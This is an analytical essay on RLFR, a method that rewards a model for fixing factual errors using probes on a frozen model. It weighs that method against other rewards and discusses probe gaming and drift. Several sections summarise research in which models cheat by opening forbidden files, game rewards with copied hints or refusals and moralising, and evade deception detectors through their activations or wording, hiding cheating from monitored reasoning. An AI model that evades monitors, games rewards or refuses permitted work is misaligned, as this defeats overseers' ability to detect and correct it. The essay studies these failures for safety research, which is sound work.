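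In an earlier version of RLFR, Goodfire's team trained a policy with the written grades as its reward. The policy made more factual errors after training, which the team attributes to the judge's poor discrimination. They found the experiment too expensive to repeat under the final setup and published no figures for it. Poor discrimination doesn't fully explain the increase, because a merely noisy reward would slow learning down, and the written grades did slightly better than chance in the selection test. The grades were probably higher for something harmful, such as confident wording. The result is a reason to be wary of untrained self-grading, but it can't show how much better the final probes are as a reward.

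### Rewards that use outside evidence

Having a model grade its own answers in writing is a weak alternative to a probe reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject model judges as a reward for long answers because even the best models make factual errors when they judge. The established method splits an answer into single claims, retrieves documents for each one, and has a model decide whether the documents support the claim. This is too slow for training without the engineering described earlier.

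Such a checker can catch errors that aren't reflected in the frozen model's activations, such as naming a chief executive who has since been replaced. Its advantage is even greater for corrections. Suppose the model writes 32 corrections of a painter's birth year, each with a different year, and the frozen model has no record of the right one. The probe may score them all about the same, or give the highest score to whichever year sounds most typical. A search can identify the right year, and rewarding the correction that contains it could in principle teach the model a new fact.

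Search-backed rewards also usually apply to the answer, whereas RLFR improves ordinary answers only as a side effect. This may explain much of the difference between RLFR's 10 per cent reduction in factual errors in ordinary answers and the 39.3 per cent reduction that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for long answers with their retrieval-based reward. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't establish that search provides better rewards than a probe. A developer could apply a probe's scores to the answer's own claims, but RLFR's results don't show how well that would work.

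Chen, Asai and colleagues use a binary reward, which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. The rule is simple, and a model can't make up for a false claim by adding true ones. But an answer with one error gets the same reward as an answer with fifteen. If answers are as long as Gemma's, with about 65 claims each, every answer in a group might contain a contradiction. All of them would then get 0, and the model would learn nothing from that group. RLFR avoids this by scoring responses to one claim at a time.

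*TruthRL* addresses a different question, which is how much an admission of ignorance should be worth. It gives 0 for the admission and −1 for a false answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for answering is above 0 only if p, the probability that the answer is true, is greater than one half, so the model should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. A larger penalty raises the threshold. With −3 for a false answer, the expected reward is 4p − 3, and the model should answer only if p is above 0.75. RLFR has no fixed threshold, because λ changes the value of a retraction throughout training to keep the mix of actions near its target.

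Rewarding a model for abstaining still requires a way to tell whether an answer is false. This is easy for short questions with known answers, but a long biography presents the same checking problem as before. Either a probe or a search can be used to do the checking.

| Reward | Source of the verdict | What it scores | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLFR | Frozen model's activations | One intervention | Cannot detect errors that leave no trace in the activations |
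| Written self-grading | Frozen model's text | One intervention | Barely distinguishes right corrections from wrong ones |
| Claim-by-claim search | Retrieved documents | The whole answer | Slow without special engineering |
| Binary retrieval reward | Pages fetched in advance | The whole answer | Treats one error and many errors alike |
| Reward for abstaining | Any method of checking answers | An answer or an admission of ignorance | Hard to apply to long answers |

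### An internal signal added to a text-based reward

Internal signals can also supplement a reward based on the text, as they do in the question-answering system from *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*. One part rewrites the question, another selects relevant documents, and a third writes the answer. All three use the same frozen language model, each with its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights.

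The usual reward for such a system is F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference answer. F1 does little to discourage unsupported additions. The paper's example is a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. A system can answer 1889, as the documents state, and then add the number of iron parts and rivets, which appear nowhere in the documents. To discourage this, the paper subtracts a risk score:

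R = α · F1 − λ · H

Here α and λ are fixed weights, and λ is unrelated to RLFR's retraction penalty. A small network, the critic, outputs H, a number between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the lengths of selected attention heads' output vectors, averaged over the answer's tokens. The selected heads are those whose outputs differ most consistently between true and false answers on TruthfulQA. The critic is also trained on TruthfulQA.

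The table gives the share of RAGTruth answers that contained unsupported claims. RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to documents. The table compares the system with the strongest earlier system that divides the work in a similar way.

| Language model | Earlier system | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.98% | 21.24% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.27% | 24.65% |
| Llama2-13B | 31.03% | 27.69% |

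The critic may not account for all of this improvement, because the systems may differ in other ways. Removing the critic from the Qwen3-8B version tests its effect more directly. Without it, average accuracy (or recall, on RAGTruth) fell by 3.31 points and average F1 by 2.59, leaving the system slightly below the earlier one on both. The critic therefore seems to account for the gain in correct answers, but this test did not measure unsupported claims.

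The critic is also a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.76 on held-out TruthfulQA pairs, compared with 0.94 for RLFR's classification probe on its own validation data. A weak signal may be enough when the reward also includes F1 against a reference answer. RLFR has no reference answers, so its probes have to be more accurate.

It is less clear whether the critic counts as a probe on a frozen model. The shared language model is frozen, but training updates an adapter used to write answers. If the critic's inputs come from the model with that adapter switched on, it works as a live probe.

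### Tasks with an exact check

Probes offer much less when a program can check the answer. In a small experiment described in a forum post, the author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the reward. The reward accepted the right answer but also the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, so for 25 − 12 it accepted both 13 and 37. The model did not find this bug until the author put the wrong number in the prompt as a hint. It then learned to copy that number, and its true accuracy fell from 64 per cent to 0 in about five training steps.

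Comparing the answer with the hint identified every copied answer. A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model began its answer, the probe was close to chance, at 0.565, so it gave no early warning. Changing the reward to require visible working did not lead the model to disguise the copying, so the kind of cheating that might have needed a probe never appeared.

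The experiment tested one small model on one task, and used the probe to detect cheating rather than as a reward. Its lesson still partly applies to factual text. Some errors are easy to check for, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a citation missing from a complete database, and a program should handle those. But no such program exists for most claims in a biography.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tested a probe as a reward on a task whose answers can be checked exactly. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a linear probe on its activations predicted success with an AUC of 0.982. Choosing the best of 16 attempts by probe score raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent, but using the same probe as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 points. The probe ran on the model being trained,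 rather than on a frozen model as in RLFR, which gives training more ways to raise the score without improving the answers. Even so, the result means that a probe's success at choosing between finished outputs, as in Gemma's selection test, does not establish that it will work as a reward.

Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's avoided the collapse. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one, and 0 for an unreadable one. A wrong answer that the probe scores at 0.95 therefore gets a reward of only 0.095, while a correct answer that it scores at 0.40 gets 0.40. The probe can influence which correct answers the model tends to give, but it can't give a wrong answer a high reward. Accuracy on the model's first attempts rose by 2.8 points, too little to rule out chance. The probe added little because a reliable checker was already available for every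 output.

### Using the probe first and a search when it is unsure

For factual text, where checking every output is expensive, the RLFR paper proposes a cascade in which the probe scores every output and a more expensive checker takes over when the probe's confidence is low. Other groups have combined probes with large models in this way to monitor systems in use, but the paper leaves using the cascade as a reward to future work.

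The cost depends on the share u of interventions that go to the checker. If a probe score costs c_p and a check costs c_s, then N interventions cost

N · (c_p + u · c_s)

At the paper's prices, 300 steps would cost about $38,000 if u were 10 per cent, a ninth of the cost of sending everything to Gemini. The actual value of u is unknown because it depends on how many scores fall in the uncertain range.

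Defining that range would first require converting the probes' scores back into probabilities, because the uneven weights in the probes' training distorted the scores. If the probes fitted the weighted data exactly, a correction with an even chance of success would score about 0.67, and a retraction with an even chance about 0.33. A single band around 0.5 would miss these most uncertain cases.

Sending individual interventions to the checker could also distort the comparison within a group. Suppose two corrections are both right, and the probe scores them 0.85 and 0.60. If only the second goes to the checker, and the checker accepts it, its reward rises to the maximum of 0.95. Training would then reinforce it more than the equally good first correction, only because the probe had scored it lower. Sending the whole group avoids this and lets all 32 interventions share most of the evidence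 from one search.

The cascade might be more useful earlier, when the system decides which claims to flag. The probes miss about four in ten false claims at the 0.7 threshold. Running a search on claims that score between, say, 0.4 and 0.7 could catch some of these false claims without flagging many more true ones.

A cascade of this kind misses errors on which the probe is confidently wrong, such as outdated facts and common misconceptions, because it sends only uncertain cases to the checker. A developer could also send a small random sample of the confident cases to estimate how often the probe is wrong about them. The labels from that sample could help train the next probe.

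## Whether the model learns to satisfy the probe without being accurate

The method's third premise is that rewarding the probe's score makes answers more accurate rather than just raising the score. Two failures would undermine this premise. The trained model could game the probe by learning to write text that scores well without being accurate, which would leave readers with false claims. Its activations could also drift until the probes no longer work on them. Drift can leave the answers unharmed, but it disables the finished system, which applies the probes to the trained model's activations to flag claims and pick interventions.

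Freezing the scoring model protects much better against drift than against gaming. A frozen model's score depends only on the text (see the gradient equation), so RLFR never directly rewards moving the trained model's activations away from what the probes detect, though they can still drift as a by-product of learning. Freezing doesn't stop the trained model from gaming the probes, because that takes only a change of wording.

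Suppose the model can correctly replace a fifth of the flagged claims, and each correct replacement scores 0.8. Its other replacements are wrong and score 0.2 in plain wording, or 0.5 in a style that the probe associates with success. If the model switches to that style for the wrong replacements, the average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.56, although the share of correct replacements stays at 20 per cent and the frozen model's score for any given text is unchanged.

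Earlier studies have shown that models can learn to evade probes during training, so neither failure is merely theoretical.

### RLFR's test for drift

Prasad and colleagues expected the probes that flag claims to keep working on the trained model, because the reward never pushed directly for or against their scores. They were less sure about the correction and retraction probes, whose scores the training maximised. To test these, they ran best-of-32 selection twice, first with the probes applied to the original Gemma's activations and then with the probes applied to the trained model's. They kept the interventions separate from the answers, and the grader judged the interventions selected in each run.

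The shares of errors fixed and correctly retracted were nearly the same whether the probes ran on the frozen model or the trained one. Prasad and colleagues infer that the probes rank interventions in the same order with either model. A working system therefore needs to keep only the trained model in memory.

The test used a single seed, and it is not very sensitive because selection hardly helps the trained model. In the inline system, the model fixes 18 per cent of caught errors with a single draw and 22 per cent with best-of-32, and part of that gain may come from the vote on which action to take. A probe that chose at random would therefore lower the share fixed by only about four points. The test set contains more than 9,000 caught errors, enough to detect a drop of that size, so the probes have probably not failed completely. But the test could miss a partial loss of ranking ability.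 Comparing the two sets of scores on the same interventions would be a stricter test.

The training run was also short, at 360 steps. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, writes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that the approach keeps working for up to "billions of tokens" of reinforcement learning. This matches the published figures, since nearly 12 million interventions of about 180 tokens each come to 2.1 billion tokens. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. In ordinary answers, the KL divergence between the original and trained models averaged less than 0.02 per token, so the probes had to handle only a small change there, though the interventions may have changed more.

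Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, but they accept that further training could reverse this. Goodfire's web account is less cautious, stating that running the probes on a frozen model lets the company scale up training without the model learning to evade its monitors. The evidence covers only one run length on one model.

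### What RLFR's results show about gaming

Comparing activations reveals little about gaming, because a false correction that misleads the probe on the frozen model will probably also mislead it on a closely related model. The two scores would then agree even though both were wrong.

The grader, which checked the interventions against the web, provides better evidence. The share of caught errors that it accepted as resolved rose substantially during training, so the model was not merely raising its probe scores. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath argues that text could fool both the probe and the grader only if the reward somehow taught the model what a stronger system would find on the web, which he considers implausible.

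His argument is convincing for invented dates and names, which a search can expose. It is weaker for mistakes that the probe learned from the grader's labels, such as accepting the vague correction about Leslie Valiant's non-existent book. Training can reward the model for such vagueness, and the grader will not mark it as an error.

A model can also learn to game the probe while becoming more accurate. To measure the gaming, a developer could compare the average probe score with the grader's acceptance rate at several points in training. If scores for corrections rose from 0.3 to 0.7 while the share of successful corrections rose only from 15 to 20 per cent, most of the increase in score would not reflect better corrections. For a fair comparison, the developer would first have to remove the distortion caused by the uneven weights in the probes' training.

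McGrath also recalls that the model became "a bit incoherent and silly" when the team trained it for longer, so they stopped. He counts this in the method's favour because the text broke down before the model learned to subvert the probe. But the model may have been gaming the whole reward, including its checks on form. If the rewards pushed it towards incoherent text, that text must have scored at least as well as the coherent alternatives. An unstable training algorithm could also have made the text incoherent, and the interview gives no reward figures that would distinguish the two explanations.

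The robot experiments described earlier are an extreme case of higher scores without more success. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, the robot's normal controller succeeded in all four test episodes, and a version that sampled movements by a different procedure succeeded in three. Choosing movements by their internal score produced only one success, no better than choosing at random. Selecting for a higher score therefore brought no visible benefit, but four episodes are too few to show that it did harm.

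### Frozen and live scoring when a model can cheat

RLFR never trained a model on a live probe for comparison. In a student experiment by Yeung and Ramaswamy, a highly accurate live probe made performance collapse, but they didn't test a frozen one, so the experiment can't show whether freezing would have helped. Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, tested both live and frozen probes on two other problems.

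One experiment studied cheating by training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The exact number was in a separate file, which the instructions told the model not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn full reward honestly by learning this pattern.

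Fel and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates forbidden actions from permitted ones. They scored each attempt by its highest value along that direction, M, and subtracted a penalty from the task reward r:

r′ = r − λ · (M − mean of M in the group) / (standard deviation of M in the group)

Here λ is at most 0.4 and is unrelated to RLFR's retraction penalty. Suppose two attempts both reach the target on the first try and earn 1.0. If one scores a standard deviation above its group's average for forbidden actions and the other a standard deviation below, a λ of 0.4 changes their rewards to 0.6 and 1.4, respectively.

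Without the penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file, and 96 to 98 per cent of attempts ended in an honest solution. This held whether the score came from a frozen model, the model in training with gradients blocked, or the model in training with gradients passing through the score. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

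Fel and colleagues then gave the same models chess puzzles, with the best move in a forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the number task | Opened the forbidden chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | 0.4% or less | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model | 0.4% or less | 71% |

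The frozen model has a clear lead in honest solutions, but freezing may not be the cause. The frozen scorer was Qwen3.6-35B, a different and much larger model than the one being trained, and its size may make it more accurate at detecting cheating. A frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model would have isolated the effect of freezing.

Drift was also measured with a probe from before the training, which started with a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two classes) of 0.98. After 150 updates, this had fallen to 0.57, close to chance, in the runs where gradients passed through the score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other runs. Blocking the gradients therefore prevented most of the drop, even with a live probe. Accuracy also fell somewhat with the frozen scorer, so removing the incentive for drift does not stop it altogether. A newly trained probe reached an accuracy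 of 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

### Frozen and live scoring of harmful answers

The second problem, harmful answers, is closer to RLFR because the internal score supplied the entire reward. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. They computed a direction v by subtracting the average activations on safe answers from the average on harmful ones:

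v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | safe)

Text earned less reward the further its activations lay along v. One version computed v once, on a frozen copy of the original model. Another recomputed it on the model in training after every update, with gradients blocked. Both were compared with an earlier method that continually retrains a probe and passes gradients through it. The table gives the results for Mistral, with harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

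| Source of the score | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Further safe prompts answered | AUC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Live probe, gradients passing | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Live direction, gradients blocked | 0.01 | 80% | 72% | 0.84 |
| Frozen direction | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

The frozen direction and the live direction both beat the live probe on harmfulness and preserve the original probe far better, so it is hard to attribute either result to freezing. A further experiment suggests that the gradients caused the damage to the probe. When Fel and colleagues took a run scored by the frozen copy and added a penalty that passed gradients through the model's activations, the original probe's AUC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one seed.

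Despite this gain, the model trained on the frozen direction refused a fifth of the safe prompts used to choose the best checkpoint, and a third of a further set of safe prompts. Fel and colleagues had required the model to answer at least 80 per cent of the first set, so the reported checkpoint is exactly at that limit. Refusing is an easy way to avoid a high harmfulness score, much as retraction was the easier way for Gemma to earn reward.

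Longer training made this worse. Although the scoring model was still frozen, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well but were useless to the person asking. This is the clearest evidence that freezing the scoring model does not prevent gaming. The original probe held up better than the text did, although Fel and colleagues warn that enough training can degrade it too, even with a frozen scoring model.

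### What carries over to factual errors

Neither experiment involved factual errors, but the finding about gradients should still apply to them, because it depends on how the probe's score is used in training and not on what the probe detects. In RLFR, no gradients pass through the probe to the model being trained.

The success against cheating is harder to transfer to factual errors. The record shows whether a model opened a file, and a program separately checked whether the model reached the target, but a false date looks just like a true one. Where the frozen Gemma has no information about the right date, the probe can rely only on cues such as wording and apparent confidence, which a model can learn to supply without becoming more accurate. Gaming is therefore more likely on facts the frozen model doesn't know than on facts it knows. Fel and colleagues' tasks have no clear counterpart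 to this difference, since a model can generally recognise a harmful answer without looking anything up.

A developer could test this by sorting flagged claims by whether the original Gemma ever produces the right answer in many attempts, then measuring how much probe scores and grader-approved corrections rise in each group. If probe scores rose equally in both groups but corrections rose only for claims the original Gemma sometimes got right, the trained model would be satisfying the probe on the other claims without becoming more accurate.

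### When training with a lie detector produces honesty

Research on lie detectors, which are usually probes that predict whether a model is being deceptive, gives some idea of when an internal signal is safe to train on. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) report that training with a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion. They also compared their detector's output for different responses to one example. The output depended strongly on whether the response was true, and the detector generalised well beyond its training data. But it relied partly on spurious cues, and they wrote a sensible response by hand that misled it. Changing the text alone can therefore mislead even a good probe, and a model produces far more texts during training than a person could test by hand.

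*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in a more natural setting. Earlier work had directly rewarded models for harmful output. In this paper's coding tasks, models learned to cheat without being directly rewarded for it, by writing the test answers into their programs instead of solving the problem. Training against a deception detector then had three kinds of outcome: the model stayed honest, it remained deceptive and escaped detection through its activations (drift), or it remained deceptive and escaped detection through its text (gaming).

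Honesty depended partly on the KL penalty. FAR.AI, the research organisation where Mohammad Taufeeque works, says in a summary on his page that a sufficiently strong KL penalty, combined with a penalty from the detector, can suppress both kinds of evasion. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath draws two more conditions from the same work: the probe must be accurate, and gradients must not pass through it. An inaccurate probe puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour.

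RLFR meets the condition on gradients, and its classification probe is accurate on familiar prompts. Its KL penalty is harder to judge, because the effect of the 0.02 coefficient depends on the scale of RLFR's rewards, and because changing the reference model partway through the run lets the model move further from the text the probes were trained on.

Drift may occur even without a detector in the reward. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary on the paper, reports that some deception probes failed after training on the coding task with no detector penalty. On subjects other than coding, their AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than chance. RLFR's comparison of activations used the same family of prompts as its training, so it would not have revealed this kind of failure.

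Lying also differs from factual error in that a model that lies has the correct answer available and could give it. When a model misstates an obscure birth date, it may have no better answer, and its only honest response would then be to express doubt.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers think that developers should not train on internal signals. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique". He argues that training against a detector teaches the model to avoid detection, so the model behaves badly and the developer can no longer tell. OpenAI found something similar when it penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model cheated less at first, but with more training the cheating returned and no longer appeared in the reasoning.

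Developers hope to use probes and similar tools to audit finished models for dangerous traits. A related objection is that these audits are less informative if the same tools were used to train the model. Commenters on the forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* also worry that companies will adopt a technique that appears to solve a problem unless someone has already proved that it hides the problem, and that the companies may then have no detector left that wasn't used in training.

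McGrath's main reply is that the outcome depends on whether the method works against gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model's weights. His example is a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate speech and learns both the arithmetic and the pirate speech. Removing the pirate part of each update doesn't prevent this, because the examples still reward pirate speech and the model learns it some other way. A method works better if the desired behaviour is also an easy way to earn the reward.

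According to the forum post, a safeguard has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if a good alternative exists, the safeguard only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. RLFR offers such alternatives, since the model can correct an error when it knows the right answer and retract the claim when it doesn't. No part of RLFR's reward favours factual errors, whereas the task reward in the number experiment favoured cheating.

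The retraction penalty weakens this defence. It makes retractions less rewarding once they become too common, even if the model is right to be unsure. When the model doesn't know the true answer, it can then earn more reward by substituting a more plausible-sounding guess than by retracting the claim. The penalty keeps answers informative, but it also gives the model more incentive to game the probe on claims where the probe has the least information.

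The forum post also argues against treating internal signals as a special case. All training rewards some imperfect substitute for what developers want, and few people object to rewarding a model's visible behaviour. One commenter points out that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe, because it computes its score from a language model's final activations. The comparison suits RLFR well, because with the scoring model frozen, the probe is a learned reward that takes text as input. The objection about hidden changes in activations is therefore much weaker against RLFR than against live probes, but the model being trained can still game the probe as it can any other learned reward.

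The post's greater concern is with methods that keep retraining the probe, which might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. This did not happen over 50 updates in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe deteriorated about as much whether or not they retrained it, and a new linear probe still worked. In a small artificial network, however, frequently identifying and removing a concept eventually hid it from linear probes, so the concern remains reasonable for longer training.

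McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with a different, more thorough set, so that audits stay informative. He concedes that the tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the second set can be. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he would not yet use these methods on a leading company's most capable model. He would first want evidence from serious trials that auditors could find problems at least as well as before.

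His colleague Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive either. He prefers problems such as factual errors, where the stakes are low and developers can measure the result carefully. This distinction is sound because a developer can discover that a probe has failed by checking a date with a web search, whereas deception may leave no evidence outside the model's activations. But that check does not show whether training for accuracy has damaged a deception probe that an auditor relies on for the same model. This could still happen, since RLFR's tests covered only its own probes.

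## Whether the trained model knows more or uses its knowledge differently

After RLFR, Gemma makes about 10 per cent fewer factual errors in its ordinary answers and resolves more of the errors that the probes catch. Neither result settles whether training added to the model's stored knowledge or changed only how the model uses it. A model's stored knowledge is the set of facts that its weights allow it to produce or recognise under some prompt, whether or not it normally states them. If training changed only how Gemma uses its knowledge, more training of the same kind can't take it beyond what the original model had stored.

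### Four ways to make fewer errors

Suppose a minor painter was born in 1874, and the original Gemma usually writes 1869 in her biography. Training could remove this error by adding the correct year, a fact the weights did not contain. If the weights already weakly linked her to 1874, training could improve recall, so that the model produces that year more often. It could also make the model leave the year out or say that it is unsure. Or it could lead the model to make a safer claim, such as that she worked in the late nineteenth century.

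These changes predict different results on four measures.

| Change | One answer to "When was she born?" | 1874 among many answers | Admissions of doubt | Claims in a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Right, where it was wrong before | Common, where it was absent before | No change | As many, and as specific |
| Better recall | Right more often | Present both before and after | No change | As many, and as specific |
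| More caution | Wrong less often, but right no more often | No more common | More | Fewer, or hedged |
| Safer claims | No change | No change | No change | As many, but vaguer or on easier points |

Only new facts would add to stored knowledge, though a single training run could produce all four changes at once. The clearest way to tell new facts from better recall is to draw many answers. If the model gives the right year with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts include it at least once is

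1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises p, the chance that one attempt gives the right year, from 0.05 to 0.6. A set of 256 attempts will almost always include the right year both before and after training. If p instead rises from 1 in 100,000 to 0.6, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right rises from 0.3 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Birth years are a poor choice for this test because a model can easily guess the right one by luck. A model that guesses evenly among 64 plausible years has a 98 per cent chance of guessing the right year at least once in 256 attempts. Names and titles have far more possible wrong answers, so lucky guesses are much rarer.

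### How much a reward can teach

RLFR gives each intervention one score, which never contains the right answer. Suppose the correct birth year is 1874 and the model changes 1869 to 1880. If the probe gives that change a low score, training makes 1880 less likely but doesn't show the model that the answer is 1874. A training text that states "born in 1874" supplies the year directly.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the general form of this argument. Ordinary training on text computes an error at every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one number for a whole output, often just success or failure. Some people conclude that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the model already has. The post therefore treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle.

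A small calculation shows the size of the gap. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If 64 birth years are equally plausible, naming the right one conveys log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A reward that only marks a guess as right or wrong conveys, on average,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the guess is right. At p = 1/64, this is about 0.12 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model is right half the time. The reward is therefore least informative, on average, about facts that the model almost never gets right.

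Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training tools, uses a figure of roughly one bit of information per episode (one scored output) to conclude that reinforcement learning needs little capacity in the weights. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, tests a similar claim that it attributes to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The task was to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The theory predicts that the number of episodes needed stays roughly constant as N increases when training supplies the number, but grows in proportion to N when training only marks guesses right or wrong. The post reports that 60 training runs agreed with the theory.

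Training on text can convey much more information than training on rewards. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares GPT-4's estimated size with the amount of data it was trained on and estimates that the model stores about 3 bits per training token. At that rate, a text of about 180 tokens, the average length of an RLFR intervention, could convey roughly 540 bits, though most would concern wording rather than facts.

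### Whether many guesses could teach a fact

The counter-argument is that small amounts of information add up. RLFR draws 32 interventions for each flagged claim. If all 32 were corrections, each equally likely to give any of 64 years, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one gave the right year, 1874. Suppose exactly one does, and scores 0.8 while the other 31 score 0.2. The mean is then about 0.22, so each wrong correction has an advantage of −0.02 and the right one has an advantage of +0.58, which is enough to push the model strongly towards the right year.

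The whole run also used nearly 12 million scores. If each carried one bit, together they could in principle specify about two million birth years. RLFR's scores are finer than right or wrong, so the limit may be higher. The model must use much of this information to learn other things, such as how to phrase an intervention, but the amount of information doesn't rule out that it also learned facts.

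The stronger objection is that the score comes from probes on a frozen model. As the comparison with search-backed rewards showed, the probes can't pick out the right year if neither they nor the frozen model contain any information about it. In that case, the reward wouldn't distinguish the right year from the wrong ones, however many guesses the trained model made.

A frozen model may also recognise a correct answer that it almost never gives, as in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues. If the trained model did eventually give that answer, a probe reward could make it do so often. This counts as better recall under the definition used here, because the frozen model could already recognise the answer, though a user would see it as new knowledge.

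Facts from the web could have reached the trained model through the probes. The probes were trained on the grader's labels for answers to the same prompts that reinforcement learning uses. The correction probe was trained for eight passes over about 489,000 graded corrections, so it may have memorised that some specific replacements were right. It could then reward the trained model for repeating them.

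Even so, facts learned this way would improve RLFR's test results only slightly, because the test prompts are different. Some facts may appear in both sets of prompts, but a painter's birth year can't be worked out from the birth years of other painters. At 32 prompts per step, the run covered at most 11,520 of the 20,040 training prompts, so most subjects probably came up once at most. New facts therefore probably don't explain most of the gain.

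### What the ordinary answers suggest

Prasad and colleagues describe the model as learning to "correct what it knew and retract what it did not", which corresponds to better recall and more caution. They are describing interventions, where the reward applies, and the model's ordinary answers are harder to interpret.

The number of claims per answer hardly changed, which counts against the idea that the trained model is cautious simply by leaving out doubtful claims. Prasad and colleagues still describe it in their web account as "inherently more cautious about unsupported claims". The model could be more cautious without making fewer claims if it now writes "around 1870" where it used to write "1869". It could also be choosing safer claims, since "born in 1874" and "born in the nineteenth century" each count as one claim. The published results include no measure of specificity, such as the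 share of claims that give an exact date or a full name.

The order in which the model learned its skills gives no clear answer either. Retractions rose early and corrections rose last, but errors in ordinary answers did not fall with either change.

The kinds of errors that disappeared are more informative. If training taught the model to act on warning signs in its own activations, errors that the probes can detect should have fallen the most. The published counts, averaged over three seeds, fit this prediction.

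| Errors per ordinary answer | Original Gemma | After RLFR | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the probes | 10.9 | 9.6 | 12% |
| Missed by the probes | 6.6 | 6.2 | 7% |

This pattern is consistent with better recall, more caution and safer claims, all of which could depend on such warning signs. But the difference is small, and drift in the trained model's activations could also have produced it. The probes ran on those activations, so they may have become slightly worse at detecting the model's errors.

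### Where the two models' predictions differ

Training also changed the model's word choices more on unsupported claims than on supported ones. The KL divergence between the two models was 31 per cent higher on unsupported claims in the original Gemma's answers (0.0166 against 0.0127) and 24 per cent higher in the trained model's. The main text of the paper by Prasad and colleagues gives the difference as 10 to 20 per cent, which doesn't match its table. The divergence varies widely between answers, with standard deviations from 0.007 to 0.012, so the averages are a poor guide to any single answer. The paper's index of results links the measurement to runs with inline interventions. If that is right, the figures partly reflect how each model continues after a correction.

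The divergence on supported claims was about four-fifths as large as on unsupported claims, so Prasad and colleagues go too far in taking the results as support for the view that training changed the model mainly on unsupported claims. The gap could also arise without training targeting unsupported claims, because the same change in a model has a larger effect where the model is unsure. For example, if training raises a token's log-odds by 0.3 everywhere, a probability of 50 per cent rises to 57 per cent, with a divergence of about 0.011, while a probability of 99 per cent rises only to 99.3 per cent, with a divergence of about 0.0004.

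Models often have lower confidence in their false claims than in their true ones, so even a change that didn't target false claims would tend to produce a larger divergence on them. A fairer comparison would match supported and unsupported tokens on which the original Gemma had equal confidence.

All four accounts predict that training makes "1869" less likely, whether the model replaces it with 1874, a vaguer date or another topic, so even a well-targeted change would not identify its cause. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would have to look at which words became more likely instead.

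### One attempt after training and 256 before it

The interventions seem to offer stronger evidence of new knowledge, because the trained model appears to find answers in one attempt that the original Gemma can't find in 256. The trained model fixes about 16.5 per cent of caught errors in a single attempt, compared with about 4 per cent for the original. The original reaches only about 14 per cent when it writes 256 interventions for each error and the probes select one.

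But the selection procedure can miss a right answer among the 256. It first chooses an action by majority vote. Suppose the original model writes 130 retractions, 100 corrections and 26 decisions to maintain, and five of the corrections give the right year, 1874. Retraction wins the vote, so the procedure discards every correction, including the five right ones. Even if correction wins, the probe can pick a wrong year.

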